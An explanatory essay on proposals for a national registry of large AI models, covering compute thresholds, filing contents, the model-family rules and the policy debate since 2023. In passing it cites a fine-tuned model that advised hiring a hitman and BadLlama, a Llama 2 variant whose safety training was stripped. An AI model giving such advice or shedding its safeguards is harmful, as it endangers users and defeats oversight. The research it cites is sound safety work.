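# Proposals for a National Registry of Large AI Models

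## What a registry of AI models is and where the idea came from

A national registry of AI models is a central government database where developers of the most powerful AI systems must record who they are, what models they have trained, how large those models are, and what they know about the models' abilities and dangers. A small group of legal scholars and policy researchers proposed one in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market. The proposal has since been developed in detail and has attracted some serious critics. New York State has gone ahead with its own law on large developers, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a registration portal open from November 2026.

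### The model of company registration

Most people know of registries through company law. To do business in a state, a company files its name, an address and the name of an agent who will accept legal papers on its behalf. Anyone the company has injured can look up that agent and begin a lawsuit by delivering the complaint to them (service of process), without first finding the shareholders. The state does not judge whether the business is a good idea when it accepts the filing. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) uses company registration as its basic example of how registration is the first step towards holding anyone to account.

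AI developers are companies, so they already appear in business registers, and a court can easily find OpenAI or Google. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that apart from ordinary business registration, the only US registration requirements that affected AI were for products, such as medical devices, that may contain it. Officials could not look up which large models a company had trained. A model registry records a company's models as well as the company itself, much as a motor vehicle department records each car as well as its owner.

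Founders want to register a company because the filing creates it and shields them from its debts. An AI model works just as well unregistered, so its developers have no similar incentive, and the law has to create one through fines or a ban on using unregistered models.

### What a developer may do the day after filing

Registration, notification and licensing are easy to confuse because all three begin with a developer filing documents with an authority. Under a registration duty, the filing takes effect by itself, so a developer that files on Monday may release its model on Tuesday. The developer faces consequences only if the filing proves false or incomplete. Under a licensing rule, release is unlawful until the authority approves it, and the authority may refuse.

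Under a notification rule, a developer tells the government when a specified event occurs, such as the start of a large training run, and then carries on. The government does not necessarily keep a standing list that the developer must update. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 worked roughly this way. It required developers to inform the government when they were training a model above a set size and to disclose the results of certain safety tests. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

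The name a statute gives a duty doesn't reliably show whether it is a registration or a licensing requirement. Hadfield lists pesticides among the products that American firms must register. But a manufacturer may not sell a new pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency has reviewed the evidence and granted the registration, so this registration is in effect a licence.

A registration scheme that lets developers start without permission can also give officials some of the powers of a licensing system later on. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, would let officials remove a developer from the registry for deceptive filings and would make it unlawful to use an unregistered model. Together, these powers would let an official halt a model that is already on sale, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch" in her 2026 paper.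 McKernon and colleagues deliberately exclude licensing from their registry. They argue that licences suit mature industries, where regulators know which precautions work, and that safety testing of AI models had not reached that stage in 2024.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A government that wants to register only the most powerful models needs a way to identify them, preferably before anyone has tested them. The usual measure is the amount of computation used to train a model.

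Today's leading models are neural networks, very long calculations that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The adjustable numbers inside the calculation are the model's parameters, or weights. For a language model the training data consist of text cut into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. During training a computer runs through the tokens and keeps correcting the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb gives it as

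C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter costs about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was released in 2024 and has 405 billion parameters. McKernon and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 trillion (1.6 × 10^13) training tokens. The rule gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13, or about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, which is about 40 per cent of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order. According to McKernon and colleagues, no model had yet crossed that threshold in mid-2024.

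Llama 3.1 is also an open-weight model, which means that Meta published the parameters and anyone can download and run them. If officials find a closed model dangerous, the developer can cut off access to it, but neither Meta nor a registrar can disable copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

Compute is more informative than the number of parameters or training tokens alone because it reflects both. A small model can be trained on an enormous amount of text, and some very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token (N in the formula is then the number of active parameters). A developer can also calculate compute from its chips and the length of the training run, without testing what the model can do. McKernon and colleagues would prefer in principle to test for dangerous abilities directly, but they judged the tests of 2024 inadequate. The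 Washington Times (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that year that he preferred thresholds of capability but accepted computing power as a possible basis for rules. Lawmakers have mostly used compute. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 for its strictest tier of general-purpose models.

The relationship between compute and capability changes over time, however. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months. At that rate, a model built two years later could match the original with between a sixth and an eighth of the compute, and so fall below a threshold that the original exceeded. Adjustments after the main training run can also change a model's behaviour a great deal while using little compute. One such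 adjustment turned GPT-3, a program for continuing text, into the conversational ChatGPT.

### Washington in the spring of 2023

Public registers of algorithms predate the debate over large AI models. McKernon and colleagues trace the first significant one to New York City, where a 2019 mayoral order led to a list of the algorithmic tools that city agencies used. China announced a national algorithm registry in 2021, chiefly to manage effects on public opinion. Both started with particular uses of software. In 2023, concern shifted to the underlying general-purpose model, which one company might build and thousands of others might use in ways nobody had listed.

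AI companies were growing more secretive about their models. OpenAI had published the sizes of its GPT-3 models, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. But its technical report for GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, the training compute and the make-up of the training data. Officials had no power to require any of this information. As Hadfield and colleagues observed that summer, they knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose about such models.

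Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry. According to a rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham took up the idea, comparing AI to nuclear power plants, which need a licence from a commission. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke AI licences, and Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about one. Marcus wanted a cabinet-level organisation and a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs.

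Montgomery disagreed and asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular high-risk uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. She saw no need for a new agency. When Graham pressed her on whether a company should need a licence to produce AI tools, she conceded that it potentially should for some of them.

Senators also heard concerns about how little was known about AI outside the companies building it. Marcus told them that one of his main worries about GPT-4 was that nobody outside OpenAI knew what it had been trained on: "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not." Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it anyway. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, wanted companies to disclose known risks and suggested something like nutrition labels for AI products. Such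 labels would inform customers, whereas the registry proposal was meant to inform the government through confidential filings.

Pillsbury, a law firm, counted Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among those at the hearing who backed a federal AI agency, but Fortune (2023) saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, a commentary from the week of the hearing, judged Altman's licensing scheme not "ready for prime time". Altman himself was less enthusiastic by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and, as Fortune (2025) reported, asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

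### From the first essay to the four positions

The registry proposal appeared eight weeks after the 2023 hearing. Gillian Hadfield, then a law and technology scholar at the University of Toronto, wrote it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that Cuéllar then led, published their essay on 12 July 2023. The three writers asked for a compulsory, confidential registry and no other new duties yet. Hadfield had been advising OpenAI on policy since 2018, as the essay's author note discloses.

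In the same month, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed registering frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their time, as part of a larger package with safety standards and enforcement powers that might extend to licensing. Late in 2023, Neel Guha and colleagues doubted in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that governments have the technical and institutional capacity to make disclosure, registration, licensing or auditing work.

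McKernon and colleagues followed in September 2024 with a full design, including data fields and penalties. Hadfield's February 2026 paper restates the case for a registry and presents it alongside two other ideas, a register of autonomous AI agents and a market in private regulators. Hadfield contributed to four of these five works, including *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly also worked on the 2024 design. The agreement among the four is therefore partly one group's view, developed over time, and should not count as four separate endorsements.

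The arguments since 2023 have settled into four positions. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly would start with registration, so that government can collect facts and build expertise before deciding on further rules. Anderljung and colleagues treat registration as groundwork for further regulation, with safety standards in view from the start. These two positions are close. Hadfield co-wrote both works, and her Carnegie essay with Cuéllar and O'Reilly also describes registration as a foundation for licensing wherever a need for it emerges. The two positions differ over how much further regulation to commit to before the filings come in.

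Opponents do not want models registered at all. Some doubt that officials could make good use of the filings or keep them safe from thieves and competitors. Others start from something like Montgomery's view that the law should regulate how AI is used, and conclude that a list of base models would be of little use.

A last group of proposals would register companies instead of models. Models are hard to list because developers constantly retrain and adjust them. McKernon and colleagues note that at least fifty models had come to share the name GPT-3, while only a handful of firms could train models at the frontier. New York's law leans toward this approach, since its register lists developers. It still depends partly on models, because a company counts as a large frontier developer only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and its group's revenue exceeded $500 million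 in the preceding calendar year.

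## The argument for registration as the first step

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argue more from ignorance than from danger. Their July 2023 essay opens with the quarrel between people who expect catastrophe from large AI models and people who call such talk Silicon Valley hype. Hadfield and colleagues take neither side, because in their view the public and its officials know too little to judge. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

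1. Only the companies building the largest models know what they are building and how they have tested it.
2. Decisions that affect the whole public should not rest on knowledge that only private companies hold.
3. Nobody yet knows which substantive rules would be right.
4. Governments should therefore first require the companies to hand over basic facts, and decide on further rules once they have them.

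### What only the companies know

Companies have always kept secrets, so the first premise needs a reason why AI is different, which Hadfield gives in her 2026 paper. A regulator worried about a car or a medical device can buy one, take it apart and test it using published science. Inventors must disclose how their technology works to get a patent. A frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, more than a university can afford, and no established science predicts how it will behave. In an experiment Hadfield cites, researchers further trained a model on examples of insecure computer code. The model then produced insecure code, as expected, but also advised users who were unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman.

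The premise is a little too strong, because outsiders can send prompts to a company's released model and study the answers. Hadfield accepts that they can learn something this way, such as whether a chatbot will encourage a user to harm themselves. But they cannot find out how often real users raise the subject, what filters the company has added, or whether it has changed the model since the test. They also cannot test unreleased models.

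Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a computer science degree, raised a different doubt at a webinar in September 2023. He was open to registration but unsure that it would tell officials much they did not already know, according to the transcript, Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). He said that very few companies or countries could train a large language model, that ChatGPT had needed about 25,000 expensive chips, and that the power such systems used could "be seen from space". Hadfield, who spoke after him, replied that she did not think officials really knew about the newest models' size, training data, capabilities and tests.

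Lieu and Hadfield both seem right, because Lieu was talking about who builds the models and Hadfield about what those developers have built. The leading developers were already well known in 2023. This weakens the essay somewhat, since its first aim is for governments to find out who is training the most sophisticated models. The case for collecting technical details is much stronger.

### Public decisions and missing rules

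The second premise would hold even if every AI company behaved well. Hadfield and colleagues grant that the companies are mostly careful about risks. But they object that only company executives, who owe their legal duties to shareholders, have the information needed to decide how fast to release models, how much disruption to accept and which tests to run first. They say it is "not democratically legitimate" for only the companies to have this knowledge.

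A confidential registry would only partly meet that complaint. Voters would not see the filings, and the officials who did would have no immediate say over how fast a company released its models. In 2026 Hadfield answered with a comparison to tax, where the state sees a firm's commercial details because it needs them to do its job, and nobody concludes that the details should be public. Legislatures could pass separate laws on public transparency. The comparison is a reasonable defence of trade secrets, but voters would have to trust officials to make good use of information that voters could not see.

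For the third premise, Hadfield points to disagreement among leading scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing. Hinton and Bengio believe that AI threatens humanity's existence and that governments should act immediately, while LeCun considers these fears ridiculous. To write a detailed statute, a legislature would have to choose between these views, and it has no good way to do so.

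Uncertainty about the rules can also justify other first steps, however. Lieu responded to it by proposing a national commission of experts, which would take evidence in public and recommend to Congress what to regulate. Unlike a commission, a registry can compel companies to answer and keeps collecting facts as they build new models. But the two are compatible, and a commission would probably do better work with a registry to draw on.

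### The three parts of the 2023 scheme

The essay proposes that each country begin with a threshold based on a model's size and capabilities, set "near and slightly above" the capabilities of GPT-4. In the United States, a secure office inside an existing federal department could run the registry at first. The essay suggests that existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might let officials start before Congress passes new legislation.

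Hadfield explained in 2026 that the GPT-4 threshold marked the limit of the state's knowledge, and that she and her co-authors made no claim about where danger begins. This answers critics who object that size is a poor measure of risk. The threshold was also hard to apply, a problem the essay does not address. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so nobody outside the company could convert "slightly above GPT-4" into a number of operations without OpenAI's help or a lot of guesswork. Hadfield expected the threshold to move over time, and she accepts that smaller models may need regulation as they become more capable.

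The second part, disclosure, would require developers to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the registry in confidence. Developers would keep the model's parameters and data files, so someone who broke into the registry could steal the descriptions but not a working model. The descriptions would still be worth stealing, so the proposal calls for strong security.

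Hadfield's later version of the list adds the safety tests a developer has run and the risks it knows about. The law would not require any particular test, so a developer that had done very little testing could honestly report that. Hadfield hopes the duty to report would at least push companies to keep better track of what they are building.

Finally, the law would forbid anyone to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. The ban would cover buyers as well as developers, and the 2023 essay includes companies, individuals and governments among the buyers. Customers would ask a developer for proof of registration, much as employers check that a new recruit has the right to work. By 2026 Hadfield was describing the duty to check as applying to commercial purchasers, which would exempt private individuals. Foreign developers would also have to register to sell in the country.

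### Confidential filings and the European draft

Hadfield and colleagues wanted to distinguish their proposal from the AI Act, which the European Union was still drafting when the essay appeared. That draft would have required developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that underlie products like ChatGPT, to enter details in a public database, though the law changed before the EU adopted it. Hadfield and colleagues preferred confidential filings. They thought some commercial details deserved protection, since companies would have less reason to innovate if rivals could read about their methods.

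The draft Act also attached other substantive duties to the models, whereas the American proposal would not necessarily add any at first. Hadfield and colleagues justify this partly by pointing out that existing law already prohibits many of the most troubling uses of a model, such as developing a biological weapon.

Secrecy has a drawback that the essay does not discuss. Rivals, academics and journalists can read a public database and may notice a false entry. If the registry is confidential, only officials can check it, and by the essay's own account they begin with little expertise. That autumn, Hadfield (2023) left more room for publicity in *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, telling Canadian legislators that limited disclosures would give both government and the public a basic view of the industry while still protecting trade secrets.

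### Whether registration exposes bad actors

Proponents claim that registration would help even before officials learned anything from the filings, by separating scrupulous developers from the rest. They expect honest companies to comply with a simple, narrow rule, and argue that anyone who evaded it would deserve a closer look from law enforcement.

One objection to registration is that developers with bad intentions will not file, so the registry will list only the people the government had least reason to worry about. Hadfield and colleagues also expect "most if not all compliance" to come from people who mean no harm, but they argue that failure to file is itself a signal.

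A missing filing would help officials decide which companies to investigate. Suppose they know of twenty companies that have trained models above the threshold, and eighteen file. Of the two that don't, one has misread the rule and one is hiding something. Officials can then investigate two companies instead of twenty, and they can penalise a failure to file without first proving that the model did harm.

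But this works only because the officials already had a list of twenty. They would not notice that a company they had never heard of was missing, so they would need a second source of information. Buyers could provide one by reporting sellers that cannot prove registration. That would help with models on the open market, but a group that trained or stole a model for its own use would have no customers to report it. Information about computing use would be a better source. At the Brookings webinar, Hadfield suggested that data centres or large providers of computing might also have to register, perhaps disclosing any use above a certain level. Officials could then compare the organisations buying enough computing to train a frontier model with those that had registered.

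A missing entry is also a less reliable sign of malice than the essay suggests. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers in general have reasons to avoid a registry, since filing takes time and may invite further regulation. A missing entry could just as easily mean reluctance or carelessness. I think the sorting argument is sound for large commercial developers, whom officials mostly know about already, but weak for covert developers, who worry officials more.

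### Four purposes for the filings

The 2024 report gives four specific purposes for a registry. The first is monitoring, in which officials would track the abilities and risks of the leading models and use the data to forecast what might come next. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and its parameter count, training data and compute. Forecasts based on these laws need accurate figures, which companies often don't disclose. In an emergency, governments could also share the information in their registries, as they share disease surveillance data during a pandemic.

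The registry would also help with enforcement, because officials could tell which models a rule covered and whom to contact about them. McKernon and colleagues hope that early contact would let officials deal with some problems informally, before heavier regulation became necessary. Their paper and the Carnegie paper both mention export controls and the ban on biological weapons as existing laws that a registry would help enforce.

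The example of export controls is less convincing than it looks. Officials enforcing them need to know who is getting access to a model, and one of the essay's own complaints is that the public cannot find this out. Yet customers are not among the four things it would have developers disclose, nor are they in the report's summary of what a registry should contain. That summary does include whether a model is open source, which would at least identify models that anyone abroad can download. For other models, officials would have to ask the developer separately, although they could use the registry to find out who the developer is.

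A third purpose is to help governments write new regulation. Legislators could use the filings to design rules that apply only to models with particular biological abilities, for example. McKernon and colleagues want such rules only where evidence shows a clear need.

The last purpose is to build expertise in government. Officials would have to read the filings and judge whether a company's safety tests were meaningful, and they would get better at this with practice. Different agencies would also come to use the same terms and work from the same facts. At Brookings, Hadfield called the registry a "seed crystal" for a future AI agency. Of the four purposes, this one depends least on a registry, because a government can also build expertise by testing models itself. The United States now has a body for such testing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce.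 Its staff would still benefit from knowing how a company had trained the model they were testing.

### What the three authors have argued since

Hadfield proposed the registry to the Canadian Parliament, which was considering an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. Her written brief of November 2023 repeated much of the Carnegie essay almost word for word but emphasised danger more. The bill dealt with harm to individuals, and she wanted it to cover systemic harm too, such as when trading algorithms interact in ways that destabilise a financial market.

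Hadfield appeared before the House of Commons industry committee on 29 January 2024 (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*). She said Canada should "swiftly establish" a mandatory registry, either in the bill or in a separate law. Under questioning, she said that no statute could list the precise concerns in advance, and that government needed infrastructure "to give us the capacity to act as we learn".

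Cuéllar and O'Reilly returned to registration in the 2024 report, but O'Reilly's own interest has been in disclosure more broadly and predates the Carnegie essay. In April 2023 he published *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, which he later summarised as a proposal to model AI governance on accounting standards. After President Biden's executive order that October, O'Reilly's *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* called for companies to keep reporting on their models over time. He suggested that a government standards body, or a non-profit like the one that sets American accounting rules, might oversee the disclosures. The Social Science Research Council's *Launching the AI Disclosures Project* (2024) then announced a research programme by O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss on what firms should disclose about AI.

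By October 2025 O'Reilly was advocating public disclosure under securities law, a very different approach from a confidential registry. *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) proposes building on the rules that require listed American companies to publish annual reports and announce important events as they happen. The Securities and Exchange Commission would define which AI incidents companies must report, and large private firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to meet similar standards. The test is materiality, meaning whether an investor would care, and the paper expressly contrasts it with capability thresholds. Investors and the public would learn far more than they would from a confidential registry, but a worrying ability discovered in a laboratory might go unreported if it seemed unlikely to affect the company's business.

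Hadfield still supports model registration, but she went further in a June 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The federal government had just ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its new model, Fable 5, on national security grounds, and Anthropic disputed that the technique at issue was dangerous. Hadfield objected that nobody had a neutral way to settle the dispute. She endorsed a bill in Congress that would require licensed private bodies to test the most powerful models to standards set by CAISI and others, and would let an attorney general ask a court to block a dangerous release.

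She wrote that state transparency laws leave AI companies "grading their own homework". The same is true of a registry that relies on developers' accounts of their own tests. In 2023 she had treated the lack of reliable knowledge as a reason to collect facts before imposing substantive rules. In 2026 she went further, arguing that adequate safety tests did not yet exist and that Congress should make verification compulsory partly so that somebody would develop them.

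## The 2024 registry design in detail

Fourteen months after the 2023 essay, McKernon and colleagues proposed a procedure detailed enough for developers to follow. It covered how a developer would know it had to register a model, what it would file, and when it would have to file again, all of which the essay had left open. McKernon and colleagues wanted the registry to collect only information that clearly served one of its purposes, and mostly information that developers already had. This was partly tactical, because AI companies had already spent heavily on lobbying and a burdensome registry would give them more to lobby against.

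### Which models qualify

A developer with a new model first compares it with four tests. It must register the model if any one of these is true:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The training data came to at least 10^14 (100 trillion) tokens.
- The model uses at least 10^12 (one trillion) active parameters as it runs.
- Training took at least 10^23 operations, and either the training data came mainly from a listed high-risk field or someone has demonstrated that the model makes such a field easier to enter.

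The listed fields are nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people, biological weapons and design, cybersecurity, and an AI system's ability to copy, adapt or improve itself.

McKernon and colleagues offer these numbers as an example. They chose them to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation. They expected governments to keep revising the numbers as developers learned to get more from the same compute.

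The first three tests overlap, because training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens stays below 10^26 operations only if it has fewer than about 167 billion active parameters. The token test therefore adds only fairly small models trained on an enormous amount of text. Likewise, a model with a trillion active parameters stays below 10^26 operations only if it is trained on fewer than about 17 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1. A more balanced model, with 300 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, would use 9 × 10^25 operations and fall below all three thresholds. In most cases, then, the compute test would decide whether a model is covered. McKernon and colleagues kept the other two tests because researchers still disputed exactly how size, data and compute combine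 to determine a model's abilities.

The fourth test has a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations. Biden's order had used this figure, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. McKernon and colleagues extended it to the other fields, since a specialised model can be dangerous without being large. They also applied it to any model with demonstrated abilities in those fields, whatever its training data.

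That last extension could cover far more models than McKernon and colleagues intended. GPT-3, from 2020, took several times 10^23 operations to train, so even a model that old would meet the compute part of the test. The rest of the test depends on what counts as a demonstration, and they do not specify who would have to carry one out or how much the model would have to help a beginner. As evidence that AI could lower the barrier to cyberattacks, they cite an article about how well ChatGPT writes malware. By that standard, ChatGPT might have met the fourth test, although they meant the thresholds to exclude every model of its time. A legislature that copied this test would need to name the evaluations that count.

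### When to file

A developer whose model qualifies must register it before giving the public access, whether by download or through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send the model requests). The developer must also be a legally recognisable entity, so an informal group of programmers would first have to form one. The design sets no minimum time between filing and release, so officials might receive a filing only hours before the model became available.

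McKernon and colleagues point out that the United States requires earlier registration in other industries, where firms must register a new drug before clinical trials, a pesticide before manufacture and a nuclear facility from the design phase. They considered an earlier date for AI models but decided against it for now. Midway through development, a company does not know how much compute it will use for fine-tuning or what the finished model will be able to do. It may also build many versions that it never releases, and registering each one would waste its time and the registrar's.

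However, a model can do harm before release if its developer loses control of it during testing or someone steals its weights. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge both dangers and say that governments should eventually get information about models in development too, which would take more staff and more cooperation from companies. Until then, a company could train a very capable model, use it internally for years and never have to register it. On this point the registry would have been weaker than Biden's order, which applied during training.

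### What the developer files

The table below sets out the filing for each fully registered model.

| Subject | What the developer files |
|---|---|
| Developer | Legal and trade names, business or tax number, legal form, address, ordinary and emergency contacts |
| Model | Family and version names, release date, whether it is on the market or withdrawn |
| Openness | Licence terms, and whether users can get the weights, training data or source code |
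| Size | Total parameters, and the average number active across a wide range of inputs |
| Compute | Operations used in training, including any retraining and fine-tuning |
| Training data | Number of tokens, and types of data chosen from a list |
| Architecture | General type, significant innovations, number and kinds of layers, any external memory, kinds of input and output |
| Hardware | Total capacity of the computing clusters, and the name of any cloud provider that runs the model |
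| Security | Measures that protect the weights, training data, source code and personal information |
| Evaluations | Types, methods and results of the tests the developer has run |
| Functions | A few plain sentences on what the model does, other major uses found during development, links to public documentation |
| Monitoring | Safety indicators tracked after release, the levels that trigger a response, the planned responses |

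A company's lawyers could fill in the first two rows in an afternoon. McKernon and colleagues list major clients and government contracts only as optional extras, along with items such as revenue, insurance and foreign ownership.

The questions about openness matter because anyone who has a model's weights can alter it. McKernon and colleagues cite BadLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 from which researchers cheaply removed the safety training. Officials would class a model as open-weight if users can get the weights but not the source code, open-source if they can get both, and closed if they can't get the weights, the source code or the training data. None of these labels fits a model whose developer publishes the source code but keeps the weights, though the developer's answers to the separate questions would still show what it had released.

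#### Margins of error

Developers may not know some figures precisely, so the design allows for error. The total number of parameters must be within 10 per cent of the true value. Reported compute must be within 10 per cent of an independent assessment, although McKernon and colleagues do not say who would carry it out. The number of training tokens must be within 5 per cent.

These margins are not fully consistent. The rules allow a developer to overstate its parameters by 10 per cent and its tokens by 5 per cent. If it then calculates compute from those figures with the 6 × N × D rule, the result will be 15.5 per cent too high, which exceeds the margin for compute. The developer could avoid this by calculating compute from its chips and training time.

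A more awkward gap is that the design gives a margin only for total parameters, even though the third test depends on active parameters. McKernon and colleagues warn that researchers had done little research on the average number of active parameters as a measure.

#### Hardware and architecture

Cluster capacity is measured in operations per second, and training compute in total operations. Officials could combine the two to estimate how soon a company might produce its next large model. Suppose a developer reports a cluster that can perform 10^20 operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. A training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would then take 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. McKernon and colleagues also suggest, less firmly, that developers report the number and models of AI chips they use, and any change that would greatly increase capacity.

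A model's architecture is the way its components fit together. Officials need a description of it to interpret the size figures, because a smaller model with a more efficient design may outperform a larger one. The description should let an expert tell the model apart from similar ones that perform differently without letting a rival copy it, which is difficult to do. McKernon and colleagues rejected a list of standard answers because designs change too quickly. They concede that developers have an incentive to stay vague when officials cannot easily check the descriptions.

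#### Tests and monitoring

Developers would have to describe each kind of evaluation they had run and how the model had done. This includes red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards. McKernon and colleagues also ask for results on individual test questions where possible, as well as overall scores. A model that gets 70 per cent on a biology test might have failed only the easy questions or only the dangerous ones, and the overall score would not show which.

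After a model's release, officials would have the developer's account of what it watches for, when it acts, and when it would tell the government about an incident, but they would not monitor the model directly. The registry need not collect incident reports itself, although McKernon and colleagues hope it would help agencies build a separate database of those reports.

### What the developer can leave out

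#### Where the training data came from

McKernon and colleagues would not initially require developers to name the sources of their training data or say whether any of it was under copyright. Their executive summary lists the "provenance" of training data among the things a registry should contain, but the detailed recommendation contradicts this and gives reasons, so it is the better guide to what they wanted.

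The main reason is that companies were likely to resist disclosing their data sources. They treat their data as an important competitive advantage, and a full account of it could expose them to lawsuits from copyright holders or from people whose private information they had used. McKernon and colleagues expected a fight over data sources to delay or disrupt the whole registry, but they left open using the registry to track copyright later.

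This omission is hard to defend if a registry should exclude only information with no clear purpose. The fourth qualifying test partly depends on what data a developer mainly used, so officials need to know something about that data. The list of data types would help only a little, because the sample list has categories for biological data and chemical toxicity but none for computer code or nuclear engineering. A developer might list only "text" for a model trained mainly on descriptions of software vulnerabilities. The developer could describe the model's speciality under its functions, but officials would have to rely on that description.

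A broad description of data sources would have been a reasonable compromise. McKernon and colleagues note that the European Union already asks developers of high-risk systems to describe in general terms where their data came from and how they obtained it.

#### Detailed hardware information

The design also leaves out data centre locations and detailed equipment inventories. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had recommended that governments collect the location of computing hardware and the number and types of chips. McKernon and colleagues thought collecting this information would create too tempting a target. A leaked list of sites could help someone plan sabotage or espionage, and details of the equipment could help an attacker break in remotely.

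Governments keep similar secrets about nuclear plants and chemical factories, but their security sometimes fails. McKernon and colleagues cite a breach, uncovered in 2015, in which hackers took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. They also cite a break-in by a nun and two other pacifists at a site that held 100 tons of enriched uranium. They concluded that detailed hardware information would give officials little immediate benefit to weigh against these risks and the companies' likely opposition.

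The case for this omission is better than the case for omitting data sources. Officials can already tell roughly what a company can train from its cluster capacity, and they could ask for an address when they had a reason to visit.

#### Any required test

Developers would not have to run any particular evaluation to register. McKernon and colleagues judged that researchers could test for some known dangers but could not yet show that a general-purpose model was safe. Such a model has too many possible uses to test, and customers can adapt it in ways its developer never tried. A compulsory but inadequate test might even do harm by convincing the public that a model that passed was safe.

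The design takes the same cautious approach to security, requiring developers to describe how they protect their weights but not to meet a minimum standard. McKernon and colleagues recommend that governments at least adopt a common scale, such as the security levels developed by RAND, an American research organisation, so that officials can compare developers' descriptions.

McKernon and colleagues want both exemptions to be temporary. They would make better evaluations a requirement for registration once researchers have produced and vetted them. Developers would then have to test qualifying models before releasing them, which is a heavier duty than reporting what they already know.

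### One entry for a family of models

Developers often release new versions of their models, and a full filing for each one would soon overwhelm everyone involved. US drug registration deals with a similar problem. According to McKernon and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company register medicines together if they have the same active ingredient and differ only in strength, but the company must register them separately if they enter the body in different ways.

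The registry would let a developer group several versions into one model family. The companies' own families are too loose for this purpose; the GPT-3 models, for example, differ greatly in size. The design therefore uses four measures: number of parameters, total training compute, amount of training data, and performance in specific dangerous abilities. The family's entry records full information about the leading version on each measure. If a new version exceeds the previous leader by 20 per cent on any measure, the developer must make a complete submission. Otherwise, the developer reports only the new version's name.

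In the following example, a developer releases four versions of a model that differ only in training compute.

| Version | Release | Training compute | What the developer files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | 2.0 × 10^26 | Full submission, which opens the family |
| B | Month 6 | 2.2 × 10^26 | Name only |
| C | Month 12 | 2.5 × 10^26 | Full submission in the same family |
| D | Month 26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | Full submission in a new family |

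The threshold is set at 2.4 × 10^26 operations, 20 per cent above the compute used for Version A. Version B used 10 per cent more compute than A and stays below the threshold, while Version C used 25 per cent more and exceeds it. Version D used no more compute than C, but its developer released it too late for it to belong to the same family.

#### Small steps and rounding

The result for version C depends on comparing it with A. McKernon and colleagues write that a new version should be compared with the most capable one so far, which could mean B. C used only about 14 per cent more compute than B, so its developer could then report just the name. A developer could also double its compute without another full submission by releasing four versions in a row, each with 19 per cent more compute than the last. The sensible fix is to compare every version with the last one that the developer registered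 in full.

The margins of error could also let a developer avoid a full submission for a version that crosses the line. Suppose the developer had reported version A as 2.2 × 10^26 operations, which is 10 per cent too high but within the rules. The line would move up to 2.64 × 10^26. The developer could then record a later version that used 2.9 × 10^26 operations as 2.61 × 10^26, which is 10 per cent too low, and report only its name, even though it used 45 per cent more compute than version A. Regulators could prevent this by requiring a full submission whenever a new version might have crossed the line.

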